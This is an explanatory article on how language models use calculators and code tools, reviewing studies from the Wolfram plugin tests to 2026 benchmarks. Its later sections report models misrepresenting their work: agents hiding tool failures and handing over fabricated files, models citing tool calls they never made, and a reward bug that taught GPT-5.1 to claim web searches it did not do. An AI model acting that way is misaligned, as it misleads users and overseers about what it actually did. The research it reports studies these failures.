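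Only Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes at any load up to 100. The researchers therefore extended its test to 400, and it began making mistakes at around 360. An example of a problem with that load is 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. Gemini 3.1 Pro also produced at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour on each format, while they took minutes. Balter and colleagues don't report how much written reasoning they allowed each model, so some of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 may come from differences in that limit.

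Long step-by-step calculations eventually fail because each added step is another chance for error. If each of N steps goes wrong independently with probability p, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − p)^N. At one error in a thousand steps, a 100-step calculation is right about 90% of the time and a 1,000-step calculation about 37% of the time. Better models lower p, and checking can catch some mistakes, so failures begin at larger problems. By 2026 the first premise no longer held for everyday sums on the best models, but it still held for big calculations, and for mid-sized ones when the model wrote out little of its working.

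Getting a model to multiply correctly is also easier than controlling which method it uses. Balter and colleagues trained add-on weights to make two Qwen models favor a particular method, such as column multiplication or rounding and adjusting. On the larger model, the add-ons turned 117 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only four. Add-ons trained only on a style of writing out the work had a similar effect, so the errors may have come more from the training itself than from the choice of method.

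### What a tool adds, according to a proof

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, proved that a tool strictly enlarges what a model can produce. The proof concerns outputs that have a realistic chance of appearing. For a question x and a small threshold ε, they define a model's empirical support as every output y with

P(y | x) ≥ ε

They then compare a model that can only write text with the same model connected to a tool. The tool-using model can do everything the other can, because it is free to ignore the tool. To show that it can do something more, Lin and Xu use a random function H. For every input, H returns a string of m bits that somebody has, in effect, chosen by tossing a coin m times, and it always returns the same string for the same input. The tool can evaluate H. The text-only model has no formula to work from, so it can only guess, and it guesses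 right with probability 2^−m. If y\* is a full answer that includes the right string, then

P_text(y\* | x) = P_tool(y\* | x) · 2^−m

For m = 256, a guess succeeds about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts. One can always choose a large enough m and a suitable ε so that y\* is above the threshold with the tool and below it without the tool.

This is a sound reason to connect a model to a tool, but it has little to do with arithmetic. A random function amounts to a huge table of facts that the model has never seen. It is more like a question about the current temperature in Timbuktu than like 742 × 89, which a model can work out by writing down the steps.

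Lin and Xu's second argument, which does apply to arithmetic, is about length. A program can check every number from 1 to 10 million with a loop of a few dozen tokens. To do the same in words, the model has to write "for n = 1", "for n = 2" and so on, so the text grows in proportion to the number of cases. At ten tokens per case it would need 100 million tokens, and Lin and Xu capped responses at 16,384 in their experiments. For any limit on response length, some problem is too long to work through in words but short enough to program. A program shortens the response less when the data are long too. Lin and Xu's example of solving a system of 1,000 equations takes a single line of Python, but only if the million coefficients are already in a file or follow from a rule.

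Neither argument shows that the model will make the right call, so neither determines c, the chance of a call in the earlier formula, or q, the chance that the query is right. The first argument assumes that the tool-using model has a reasonable chance of producing y\*, including the call. The theorem also relies on the model being free to ignore the tool, but a real model may use the tool when it would do better without it.

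The experiments in the same paper illustrate both points. Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to use Python and gave it 512 hard competition problems, with 256 attempts at each. Of these problems, 15.4% were solved only by the tool-using model and 1.8% only by the text-only model. The text-only model seems not to have had the same extra training, which may account for some of the gain. Even on the problems that depended least on computation, the tool-using model was ahead by about nine percentage points, partly because it used code to test guesses before trying to prove them.

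On one problem from the AIME, an American high-school competition, the model never called Python in four of its 16 attempts. After Lin and Xu changed the training to reward early use of code, the model called Python in all 16 attempts at that problem, and the median number of calls rose from two to 13. The change gave the developers control over when the model used the tool, but accuracy on the competition as a whole did not measurably change.

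### Code against written reasoning

*Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, November 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison. Liu, who works at Google, asked mainly Google's models to count things in diagrams. A typical diagram is a grid of points joined by lines, with some lines missing. One question asks for the number of spanning trees, which are the ways to keep some of the lines so that they connect all the points without forming a loop. Another asks how many routes lead from one corner to the opposite one without visiting a point twice. One four-by-five grid of points in the paper has 324,268 spanning trees and 200 such routes.

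The main model, Gemini 3.8 Flash on a low reasoning setting, answered 392 questions twice, once by written reasoning and once by writing a program that another computer ran. It got 63% right by written reasoning and 93% with a program. With written reasoning, the size of the answer mattered most, and each tenfold increase divided the odds of success by about 2.4. Of 292 attempts at questions with answers of a million or more, two were right.

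Having the right method didn't help the model much, because it had trouble carrying the method out. For counting spanning trees, it used the standard determinant formula in its programs without prompting. When Liu named the relevant theorem or algorithm in the prompt for written reasoning, accuracy changed by at most eight percentage points on all but one type of question. Zhang found the same gap between explaining a method and carrying it out in a much older model.

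Raising the reasoning setting from low to high increased accuracy on the two harder classes of question from 69% to 92% and from 67% to 83%. It also increased the text per question from about 5,700 tokens to 27,400, while the programs took about 1,700. On ordinary diagrams, a model that reasons at length can therefore come close to the accuracy of one that writes code, but it produces roughly 16 times as much text.

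On the largest grids, where answers ran to 37 digits or so, the gap was as wide as it could be:

| Method on the largest grids | Correct |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0 of 60 |
| Program written from an exact list of the lines | 57 of 60 |
| Program written in one go from the image | 6 of 60 |

The last row shows that an exact tool can still return a wrong answer when the model gives it the wrong input. The Python interpreter worked as well as before, but the model had misread the image and put the wrong grid into the program. Liu examined 101 wrong programs from a related test, in which the model also had to classify the problem before coding. Of these, 53 gave the correct answer for the wrong diagram, and only nine gave a wrong answer for the right one. The effective remedy was to have the model read the image again after rotating it, and to check any line where the two readings disagreed.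 That produced exact readings of 86 out of 96 large grids, compared with 57 when the model read the same upright image twice.

### When an exact tool gives a wrong answer

A program can also lose accuracy by rounding. Wolfram's example, 3 to the power 73, has 35 digits. In Python, 3\*\*73 gives all of them, but 3.0\*\*73 gives only about the first 16, because the decimal point makes Python use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Both results are correct by the rules of the language, so a model that writes the second version gets no error message, although it has requested a slightly different calculation. A program that computed Liu's 37-digit counts in ordinary floating-point numbers would lose digits in the same way.

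A model can also choose the wrong method, such as treating the Earth as a sphere when a surveyor needs the distance. Carbone (2025) warns in *Advancing Mathematics Research with Generative AI* that models can still call functions that don't exist. That mistake is fairly harmless because it stops the program, but a program that runs without an error and computes the wrong thing is worse.

This narrows the second premise without refuting it. A tool's answer is exact for the query it receives, given its data, number format and method. In the earlier formula, t was the chance of a right result from a right query. It can stay near 1 in all these cases if we count a misread diagram or a stray decimal point as a bad query, which puts the error in q. Either way, a user who sees a 37-digit number from a Python program will find it very convincing.

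### Calculators inside the network

In the designs described so far, the model uses the calculator by writing a text request. OccamLLM and various "gated calculator" designs instead place a small module that does exact arithmetic alongside the network's own layers. The network's internal state selects the numbers and the operation, and a learned switch determines whether the module's result goes into the output. The model writes no request, and no orchestrator has to stop it and wait for a reply.

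Whether or not this counts as delegation, the accuracy argument carries over almost unchanged, because the arithmetic follows fixed rules that a programmer wrote, as in Wolfram|Alpha. The module is exact, and the system fails when the network sends it the wrong numbers or doesn't switch it on. c and q still describe these failures, even though nothing in the text corresponds to them.

Wei's tiny network is also hard to classify, but for a different reason. It learned its rule from examples, but Wei designed the grid, the rounding and the loop that repeats the rule. So it is closer to a calculator with one learned part than to a chatbot that has learned to multiply.

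A network can also do the computation itself and use a tool only for memory. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) studies state space models, a type of network whose memory stays the same size however long the text becomes. A fixed memory can lead to only a limited number of different outputs, so such a model provably fails once a task has too many possible answers. Writing out more steps or making a single tool call doesn't help, but repeated calls to an outside memory do, if training examples show the model how to use it. One model trained on sums of up to five digits went on to add numbers of 1,000 digits, doing all the adding itself and using the tool only to store and return the digits.

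Control depends on whether the request passes through a point where people can see it and stop it. The Wolfram plugin had an off switch and a box that showed the request, but a calculator inside the network has neither by default. Its developer could build in an off switch and record each operation and its inputs, which would make it about as easy to inspect as a plugin. Without such a record, a user would have to judge the answer much as if the model had worked it out without a calculator.

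## One set of 105 problems, with tools and without

Unlike a multiplication problem, most questions in science require someone to work out what to calculate and then turn the result back into an answer. In the summer of 2023, computer scientists Ernest Davis of New York University and Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin tested how well GPT-4 did this with the Wolfram plugin and with OpenAI's Code Interpreter. Davis is often skeptical of OpenAI's claims, while Aaronson was on leave to work for the company. Aaronson called the project an "adversarial collaboration" in *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*.

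### The problems and the scores

Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, used 105 problems of their own, in three sets.

Davis wrote 32 "arbitrary numerical" problems, which need only fairly elementary science but several steps of calculation. One is to find the mass of chlorine gas in a triangular prism of a given size, at the freezing point of mercury and a pressure of two atmospheres. GPT-4 got this right with either plugin.

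Davis also wrote 53 "calculation-free" questions, which a person with a map or an encyclopedia can answer without a calculator. One question is whether two people could each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other. They could, since the lake is about 300 miles long, but GPT-4 treated the lake as a point and said no.

Aaronson's 20 "motivated numerical" problems are questions someone might ask out of curiosity. He thought of one on a flight from New York to Tel Aviv: how much time would the plane save by going through a straight tunnel in the Earth? The answer is about 50 minutes. GPT-4 gave 49 minutes with Wolfram. With Code Interpreter, it gave no time saved and attributed this to the Earth's slightly flattened shape.

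Davis and Aaronson wrote the questions and answers before they began testing, and started a new chat for nearly every problem. They graded all the output by hand. A numerical answer within 1% of theirs usually counted as right, and a nearly correct answer could earn partial credit.

| Problem set | Problems | Score with Wolfram | Score with Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numerical | 32 | 8.25 | 10 |
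| Calculation-free | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 |
| Motivated numerical | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 |

Random guessing would score about 22.6 on the calculation-free set, so neither system did very well there. Davis and Aaronson point out that the totals mean little by themselves, because a different choice of problems would have changed them. They guessed that the systems performed about as well as a middling undergraduate. Each plugin solved problems the other missed, and their scores are too close to rank them.

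The scores also don't measure reliability, because Davis and Aaronson ran most problems only once. By accident, they twice asked GPT-4 with Code Interpreter for the probability that a random 100-digit number is prime. The first answer, about 0.44%, was right. The second was off by a factor of 2.3 because GPT-4 took the natural logarithm of 10 to be 1.

The tests also provide a little evidence on control. In many tests on the first set, the prompt ended with a request to write all calculations in LaTeX, a typesetting format. GPT-4 sometimes did so, "but not at all reliably".

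### Failures between the model and the tool

Davis and Aaronson emphasized what they called interface failures, in which GPT-4 had trouble getting anything useful out of a plugin. These failures directly test the argument for delegation, whose last four premises each failed at least once.

**The model calls the tool when it needs to.** *"Arbitrary Numerical" Science Problems* (Davis and Aaronson, 2024), the annotated transcripts for the first set, includes a problem about two bank accounts. Joe starts with $1,000, earns 5% a year and adds $500 every January. Jim starts with $900 and earns 10%. The task is to find when Jim will have more money than Joe. With Wolfram, GPT-4 ran the calculation year by year and correctly answered 53 years. With Code Interpreter, it wrote no code. It worked through the first few years in text, left out most of Joe's deposits, and treated $1,449.46 as more than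 $1,823.26. Its answer was 2005, about 50 years too early. A Python loop of four or five lines would have avoided the bad comparison, though not necessarily the missing deposits.

GPT-4 also never used either plugin to sort a list. On one question it recalled the right ending dates for 11 historical events but ordered them so badly that it scored 0.25.

Twelve other questions named three cities and asked whether they were in clockwise or counterclockwise order on a map. With the Wolfram plugin, GPT-4 looked up the coordinates, judged the direction itself and got five right. With Code Interpreter it looked nothing up, ran no code and got nine right. Guessing would get six on average, so the gap may be luck. But once the coordinates are known, the direction follows from the sign of

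(x₂ − x₁)(y₃ − y₁) − (x₃ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁)

where x is longitude, y is latitude and a negative result means clockwise. Either tool could have evaluated this. GPT-4 used Wolfram for the easy part of the question and did the hard part without it.

Another problem in the first set describes two stars, of five and ten solar masses, that orbit each other every four years. The task is to find the distance between them in astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the Sun). With Wolfram, GPT-4 set up the physics correctly and got the right distance in meters, 9.29 × 10¹¹. It then only had to divide by 1.496 × 10¹¹ to get 6.21 astronomical units. GPT-4 called Wolfram eight times and never managed the conversion. Davis and Aaronson gave it 0.75 of a point.

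Some of GPT-4's queries gave Wolfram nothing to compute. *"Motivated" Numerical Science Problems* (Aaronson and Davis, 2023) records an attempt to calculate how much antimatter a spacecraft would need to reach the nearest star in one year of the crew's time. GPT-4 started from a change in speed of twice the speed of light, and Wolfram returned a complex number. Several steps later GPT-4 sent the query "F = m*a; F", and Wolfram returned "a m", which is the same formula with the letters in alphabetical order. GPT-4 also tried to store the energy in a variable called E, which Wolfram Language reserves for the number 2.718…. It apologized, switched to another name, and soon made the same mistake again.

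A small change in the user's wording could make a failed query succeed. One problem asks for the Shannon entropy (a measure of uncertainty, in bits) of a particular distribution over the whole numbers. Wolfram returned the sum unevaluated, and GPT-4 gave no answer. When Davis and Aaronson added "to 3 digit accuracy" to the question, GPT-4 put the sum inside Wolfram's command for numerical evaluation and got the correct answer, 2.36. The same change didn't help with Code Interpreter, where GPT-4 made an algebra mistake and said that the entropy was infinite.

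The best-known failure in *"Calculation-Free" Science Problems* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) involves the Hundred Years' War, which lasted from 1337 to 1453. GPT-4 had to answer three questions in a row about the same 11 events. The first asked for them in order of duration. Wolfram|Alpha returned dates for a different conflict, the rivalry between the Capetian and Plantagenet dynasties from 1159 to 1259. GPT-4 accepted those dates but still got the order right. The second question asked for the events by starting date. GPT-4 called Wolfram 40 times for the date of the war, with queries such as "Hundred Years War period", but kept getting the dynastic rivalry and finally stopped without answering. On the third question, which asked for the ending dates, GPT-4 didn't call the plugin and gave the correct dates for the war from memory.

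The queries were reasonable, so the first fault was in the tool's data or in how the tool matched names to events. The second was that GPT-4 called the tool unnecessarily. In the earlier formula, q·t·r was close to zero for this fact and a was probably close to 1, so every call made a right answer less likely.

Wolfram's numerical routines can also give wrong results. Aaronson's favorite among Davis's problems is to find the average wavelength of photons whose energies follow a bell curve around 2 electronvolts, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A photon's wavelength is a constant divided by its energy, and the curve is tiny but still above zero near zero energy, so the average is infinite. GPT-4 wrote the correct integral. According to Davis and Aaronson, a warning in Wolfram's reply meant that Wolfram had estimated the integral as zero, probably because its sample points all missed the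 narrow peak. GPT-4's program then divided by that zero, so the "ComplexInfinity" in the reply only looked like the right answer. GPT-4 suspected that the integral didn't converge, but treated this as a technical problem and never concluded that the average was infinite.

**The model reports the answer faithfully.** Aaronson asked for the probability that a random 100-by-100 matrix of zeros and ones is invertible, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. It is

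(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8) ⋯ (1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.289

GPT-4 sent Wolfram the right product, and Wolfram returned an exact fraction with a 1,521-digit numerator and a 1,522-digit denominator. GPT-4 reported this as roughly 4.59 × 10³⁰¹ divided by 1.59 × 10³⁰². Both numbers are far too small, but their ratio happens to be the correct 0.289. GPT-4 then told the user that the result was "a very small number, close to zero". With Code Interpreter, it requested a decimal and correctly reported 28.9%. The exact fraction was less useful than an approximation would have been, because GPT-4 couldn't interpret it.

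### How much better interfaces would have helped

Davis and Aaronson concluded that fixing the interface failures "seems like a central challenge" in making GPT-4 reliable for college-level calculations. But their notes on the first problem set suggest that misunderstood problems and wrong analyses were a larger challenge. GPT-4 with Wolfram scored zero on 23 of the 32 problems in that set, and Davis and Aaronson attributed 16 of those zeros to one of these two errors.

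In one of these problems, a 4-centimeter cube of rock is placed on the bottom of a cylindrical container that is 8 centimeters across and contains 200 cubic centimeters of water. The task is to find the new height of the water, which is 5.25 centimeters. GPT-4 answered 2.72 because it subtracted the rock's volume from the water's instead of adding it. An exact calculator can't prevent that kind of mistake. With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 solved this problem but made similar mistakes on others.

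Writing a program can also be a bad choice. Davis asked for the chance that two random points in a sphere of radius 10 million lie within a distance of 1 of each other. The answer is 10⁻²¹. With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 wrote a simulation that picked random pairs of points and counted the close ones. It found none, so GPT-4 answered zero. The simulation would have needed about 10²¹ pairs to expect one close pair.

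In the formula, all of this lowers q, the chance that the model sends a correct query. q depends on both understanding the problem and wording the request, and better instructions or a tool that accepts looser input would help only with the wording. Sorting the errors required judgment, and Davis and Aaronson themselves called it "reckless anthropomorphism". Still, it suggests that most of the failures on this set would have remained even with a perfect interface.

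They both thought the plugins would be more useful with a person checking the results and rephrasing the questions. Aaronson guessed that such a team could beat all but the very best people working alone, though he had no data to show it.

### The same problems without a plugin

Davis and Aaronson were confident that the plugins had made GPT-4 much better at these problems, but they tested GPT-4 alone on only a few of them. Those few results are good evidence that it needed help with arithmetic. For the gravitational pull between two hollow metal spheres, GPT-4 alone chose the right formulas but got a force about 8,000 times too small, while with either plugin it was correct. GPT-4 alone also set up the chlorine problem properly but got the arithmetic wrong.

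In September 2024 Davis gave all 105 problems to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which had neither plugin, and counted 90 of its answers as right (Davis 2024, *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*). The table compares that count with the number of problems on which the 2023 systems earned full marks.

| Problem set | Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
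|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numerical | 32 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| Calculation-free | 53 | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| Motivated numerical | 20 | 13 | 11 | 18 |
| Total | 105 | 47 | 52 | 90 |

Davis gives 53 for Code Interpreter, one more than the total in the 2023 score tables. His count for o1-preview is also a little generous. He ran only three of the 12 questions about clockwise cities but credited the model with all 12. Without the nine he skipped, the result is 81 out of 96, or 84% instead of 86%. He also describes slips on problems 12 and 20 but doesn't count them as wrong. These differences are far too small to close the gap with GPT-4.

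Davis and Aaronson's experiments cover only the old model with tools and the new one without, so the gap does not show that tools are useless or that removing them helped. Since o1-preview was newer and trained differently, its lead could come entirely from being a better model, and it might have scored higher still with Python. A proper test would run each model both with and without tools.

Another possible explanation, which Davis himself raises, is that o1-preview saw some of the problems and solutions in training. They had been on his website since August 2023.

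The comparison shows that by late 2024 a model without tools could easily beat an 18-month-old model that had them. The biggest proportional gain was on the arbitrary numerical problems, where misunderstanding had lowered scores the most, as one would expect if better reasoning had fixed mistakes that a calculator could not. Spatial problems remained a weak point. Most of o1-preview's errors on the calculation-free set were on questions about what an astronaut on the Moon would see during an eclipse. In 2023, GPT-4 hadn't called a plugin on any of the eclipse questions.

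### Twenty problems in 2025

In June 2025, Davis came closer to a direct comparison. *A set of 20 handcrafted problems* (Davis, 2025) tested o4-mini-high, a small OpenAI reasoning model on its high-effort setting, on 17 new math problems and three from earlier collections. The model scored 65% with web search off and about 83% with it on. A larger model, o3, scored between 68% and 78%, depending on how much partial credit it deserved.

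Davis was not sure why web search should help. The model did better with it on four problems, mostly in geometry, and he couldn't see what it might have looked up for any of them. Only one part of one problem, on a special kind of prime number, seemed to need a search. On the only problem where the model showed signs of searching, it listed seven references, none of them helpful, and got the answer wrong. OpenAI had published almost nothing about what the option did. It had said at launch that these models could use every tool in ChatGPT, including Python, so the model may still have had access to other tools when web search was off.

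The difference may also be due to chance. Davis calculated that if the two versions were equally good, a result this lopsided would come up at most about 5% of the time. He added that this was "really not a kosher way to do statistics", because the problems weren't a random sample of anything.

In one problem from the 2023 collection, a satellite in a polar orbit is heading south and passes directly above a point at 40 degrees north. The task is to find when it will next cross the plane that contains the 40-degree circle of latitude. That plane cuts through the Earth parallel to the equator, so the satellite is still well north of it when directly above the circle, and reaches it about 80 minutes later. GPT-4 missed this distinction with both plugins, as did all three versions tested in 2025.

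Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists no later run of the 105 problems. The models of 2026 are far stronger than any he tested on them and would probably get nearly all of them right. But the problems have been online for more than three years, so a high score would no longer show whether a model had worked out the answers or had already read them.

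## Calling the tool, asking the right question and using the answer

In 2023 Mike Loukides, who writes for the technology publisher O'Reilly, tried the Wolfram plugin with GPT-4. He multiplied two eight-digit primes and asked ChatGPT whether the 16-digit product was prime. ChatGPT sent the question to Wolfram and came back with the right factors. His calculus questions went to Wolfram too. ChatGPT answered 3 + 5 by itself, which was reasonable. Then he asked for 123456789 + 98776543321. ChatGPT again left the plugin alone, and this time it got the sum wrong. (The answer is 98,900,000,110.)

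Addition is about the easiest thing Wolfram|Alpha can do, so the tool wasn't the problem. Loukides said he couldn't tell how complex a problem has to be before ChatGPT passes it to Wolfram|Alpha. The plugin's manifest set no such threshold and left the decision to the model.

Since Davis and Aaronson's tests that summer, researchers have used thousands of questions to measure how well models choose when to call a tool, write queries for it and report its answers.

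### Needless calls and missing calls

A model can call a tool too often as well as too seldom. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, defined a tool overuse rate,

O = α · β

where α is the share of all questions that the model can answer correctly without tools, and β is the share of those questions on which it calls a tool anyway. A model that can solve 80% of a test unaided and calls a tool on half of those problems has a rate of 40%. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, the two small open models they tested made needless calls more than 30% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B's rate was above 50%.

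They also gave 50 GSM8K problems to two agent systems built on GPT models, with instructions to use tools only when necessary. None of the 50 needed a tool, but XAgent made 44 tool calls and AgentGPT made 16. AgentGPT sometimes called its code-writing tool after it had already produced the answer. The agents took about ten times as long as GPT alone.

A needless call mostly wastes time and money, while a missing call, like the one in Loukides's trial, can produce a wrong answer. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted both for four small open models. They first ran 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times each without a calculator. If a model failed a problem even once, they classed it as one where that model needed the tool. Then they offered the calculator and recorded whether the model called it. The models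 made the wrong choice on 26.5% to 54.0% of the problems. Their counts work out to these call rates:

| Model | Called the calculator when it needed it | Called it when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% |

Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator more often on problems it could already solve than on problems it couldn't. Under this test, a model that is right nine times in ten still counts as needing help, so failing to call the calculator would have done little harm in some cases.

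Commercial models have the same trouble. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) sorted the GSM8K problems into easy and hard separately for each model, counting a problem as easy if the model solved it in at least half of eight attempts without tools. Gemini 3 Pro called tools almost as often on easy problems (0.86 calls per problem) as on hard ones (0.88). With tools, its accuracy rose from 12% to 63% on the hard problems but fell from 98% to 86% on the easy ones. GPT-5.2 made far fewer calls, 0.10 per easy problem and 0.20 per hard one, and its accuracy on the hard problems rose by only six percentage points.

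The sorting slightly exaggerates the gains, because some problems end up in the hard group through bad luck and would score higher on a second try anyway. But luck can't easily explain a 12-point fall on problems that Gemini had been solving 98% of the time. In the earlier formula, q·t·r was below a on those problems, so calling the tool made the answers worse.

Language models can call tools badly even when their internal state indicates whether they need one, as Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. Their tasks included arithmetic with increasingly large numbers, facts that ranged from famous to fictional, and procedures to trace step by step. For six open models, they recorded the network's internal state just before the first token of the reply and trained a probe, a linear classifier, to predict from that state whether the model would fail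 without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. The models' actual tool calls distinguished far less well between such tasks, and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy ones.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues trained a second probe to predict whether the model would call a tool. In the late layers, the direction in the internal state that marks "needs a tool" was almost at right angles to the one that marks "will call a tool", so a strong signal of need did little to trigger a call. They call this a knowing-doing gap, though "knowing" may overstate the finding, because long numbers make a problem hard and a probe can detect their length whether or not the network uses it to judge its own limits. A model's written statements about its need for a tool are also a poor guide. *To Call or Not to Call* reports that they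 don't match the real benefit and shift with small changes to the prompt.

### How benchmarks score a call

Developers usually test queries with function-calling benchmarks, and the best known is the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The model gets a question and descriptions of one or more functions, and a program compares its call with the expected one. For the Tokyo question, the function might be called `distance` and take two cities and a unit. A call fails if it names the wrong function, leaves out a required argument or gives a wrong value, such as miles when the user asked for kilometers. Another part of the benchmark offers only functions unrelated to the question, so any call is an error.

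*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 79.8% on the calls and 83.8% on the irrelevant functions, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.8% and 35.6%. A year later, the leading models that Zeng and colleagues tested averaged 80.2% on irrelevant functions, so they still called an irrelevant one about one time in five. Open models averaged 62.5%.

Neither score means much without the other. In *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), a study of small models, one model never called a tool when it shouldn't have, but it made only one call in 238 prompts.

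BFCL's irrelevance test also doesn't record what a model does instead of calling a tool. Ross and colleagues therefore built a benchmark with four possible responses: call a tool, ask for missing information, admit that no answer is possible, or answer directly. Every question depends on a tool, so a direct answer is always made up. GPT-4o responded correctly 61.3% of the time. Several open models asked for missing information in over half the cases where they should have, but still often called a tool with a value the user had never given. The small models in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* picked the right tool but didn't include the user's full search phrase in the query.

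A call can also be valid in every respect and ask the wrong question. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, give an example from a problem about counting arrangements, where arrangements that differ only by a symmetry count as one. The standard method is Burnside's lemma,

N = (1/|G|) · Σ Fix(g)

where |G| is the number of symmetries and Fix(g) is the number of arrangements that symmetry g leaves unchanged. A reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, worked through this in text and got 2420/32 = 75.625. A count has to be a whole number, so something was wrong. The model then wrote a Python program to check its work, but it copied its mistaken assumption about reflections into the program. The program also rounded the result down to a whole number. Python returned 75, and the model gave that as its answer. The right answer is 88.

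The program ran without an error message, and Python correctly performed the calculation in the model's code. A benchmark that checks function names and arguments would have found no error. Only someone who knew the mathematics, or who noticed the 75.625 earlier in the reasoning, could have seen that the code specified the wrong calculation.

### Results that go astray

Wolfram's *Q&A from April 18, 2023* includes a poem that ChatGPT wrote about the world's tallest buildings after looking them up with the plugin. ChatGPT correctly used the Burj Khalifa's height, 2,717 feet, in code for a chart, but wrote it as "two thousand seven seventeen" in the poem. Wolfram's staff said ChatGPT could still make things up with the plugin on, because it still does its own reasoning around the results.

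*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured how often such things happen. The benchmark has 750 questions that need a tool, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Its mock tools return prepared values that differ from what a model is likely to remember, so if the prepared value appears in the answer, the model must have used the result. A rule-based program and two language models judged each answer by majority vote. The table shows six of the 19 models tested.

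| Model | Made no valid call | Ignored the result | Added invented data | Used the result correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 79.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 79.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 47.3% |

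Models can rarely answer these questions from memory, so a is close to zero and the last column is roughly c·q·t·r. Grok-4.3 made a valid call 88% of the time and used the result correctly in 98% of those cases. These rates happen to be very close to the made-up values of c and r in the earlier example. The benchmark is a weaker test of q, because the tools return prepared values.

For every model in the table except Llama-3.1-8B, failing to call a tool hurt performance far more than misusing the result. When Llama-3.1-8B did call a tool, it ignored the result more than a third of the time. On another 250 questions that didn't need a tool, it called one 98% of the time, while most of the other models almost never did.

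Models ignored results most often in finance. By the rule-based program's count, the median rate there was about 12%, compared with less than 1% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and market values may compete with the ones the tool returns.

ToolFailBench gives full marks for trusting a tool that contradicts what the model has learned, which is the right policy when the tool is reliable. When the tool is faulty, a model that follows this policy passes the error on to the user, as GPT-4 did when it accepted Wolfram's dates for the wrong medieval conflict. A high score is therefore no evidence that a model would notice a faulty tool, and may even suggest that it wouldn't. To do well with both reliable and faulty tools, a model has to judge whether the tool or its own memory is more likely to be right.

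A tool may also fail visibly, and the agent may then hide the failure from the user. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that do this when a tool is broken or a file is missing. For example, an agent may report a successful download and hand over a file it made up, which in medicine could be a patient's record.

### Calls that never happened

Two small models that Soni left out of the main results made no valid calls on the questions that needed a tool, though for one of them the software that reads the calls may have been partly the cause. In several cases, the models still opened the answer with "Per" and the tool's name, followed by plausible figures. Claude 3.5 Haiku had done much the same when it claimed to have used a calculator for a cosine.

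*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) studied what makes such inventions more common. The researchers wrote questions that each required one of 296 tools, such as a question about the current time in a particular town, and withheld that tool. When it had no tools, Qwen2.5-7B invented one, or its output, on 34.8% of the questions. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train the model to reason in text before calling tools. After this training, the rate rose to 90.2% when the model had no tools, and from 54.7% to 100% when it had an irrelevant one.

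On an ordinary function-calling test, the same training raised the model's score from 13.6% to 23.5%, so a developer who looked only at that score would have seen a clear improvement. Training without the written reasoning raised the rate of invention much less, to 41.4%. Training on math problems that involved no tools also raised it. Instructions in the prompt hardly reduced the rate, while training the model to prefer honest replies reduced it but made the model noticeably less useful.

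A faulty reward can also teach a model to misrepresent what it did with a real tool. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser as a calculator and then wrote as if it had searched the web, because a training bug had rewarded superficial use of the web tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes this behavior in its pre-release checks for deception. OpenAI had the new model write a new final reply to recent de-identified conversations, then used automatic labels to estimate how often each behavior would occur. The company judged a very significant increase in such behavior unlikely.

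Newer models are better in some of these respects. Yin and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, a generation after Qwen2.5-7B, invented tools on only about 5% of the questions when it had none. Turning on its reasoning still raised the rate slightly, and the rate was 57% when the model was given an irrelevant tool. In Soni's table, Qwen3.6-27B ignores results much less often than Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024, but it skips more of the calls it needs and has a lower overall score. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better, but the Qwen results suggest that progress on one kind of failure doesn't guarantee progress on the others.

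### Teaching a model to use a tool

How often a model calls a tool needlessly depends largely on what its training rewards. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, needless calls go unpenalized. Zeng and colleagues saw the number of calls rise during such training. When they also rewarded efficiency, calls fell by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model, with no loss of accuracy.

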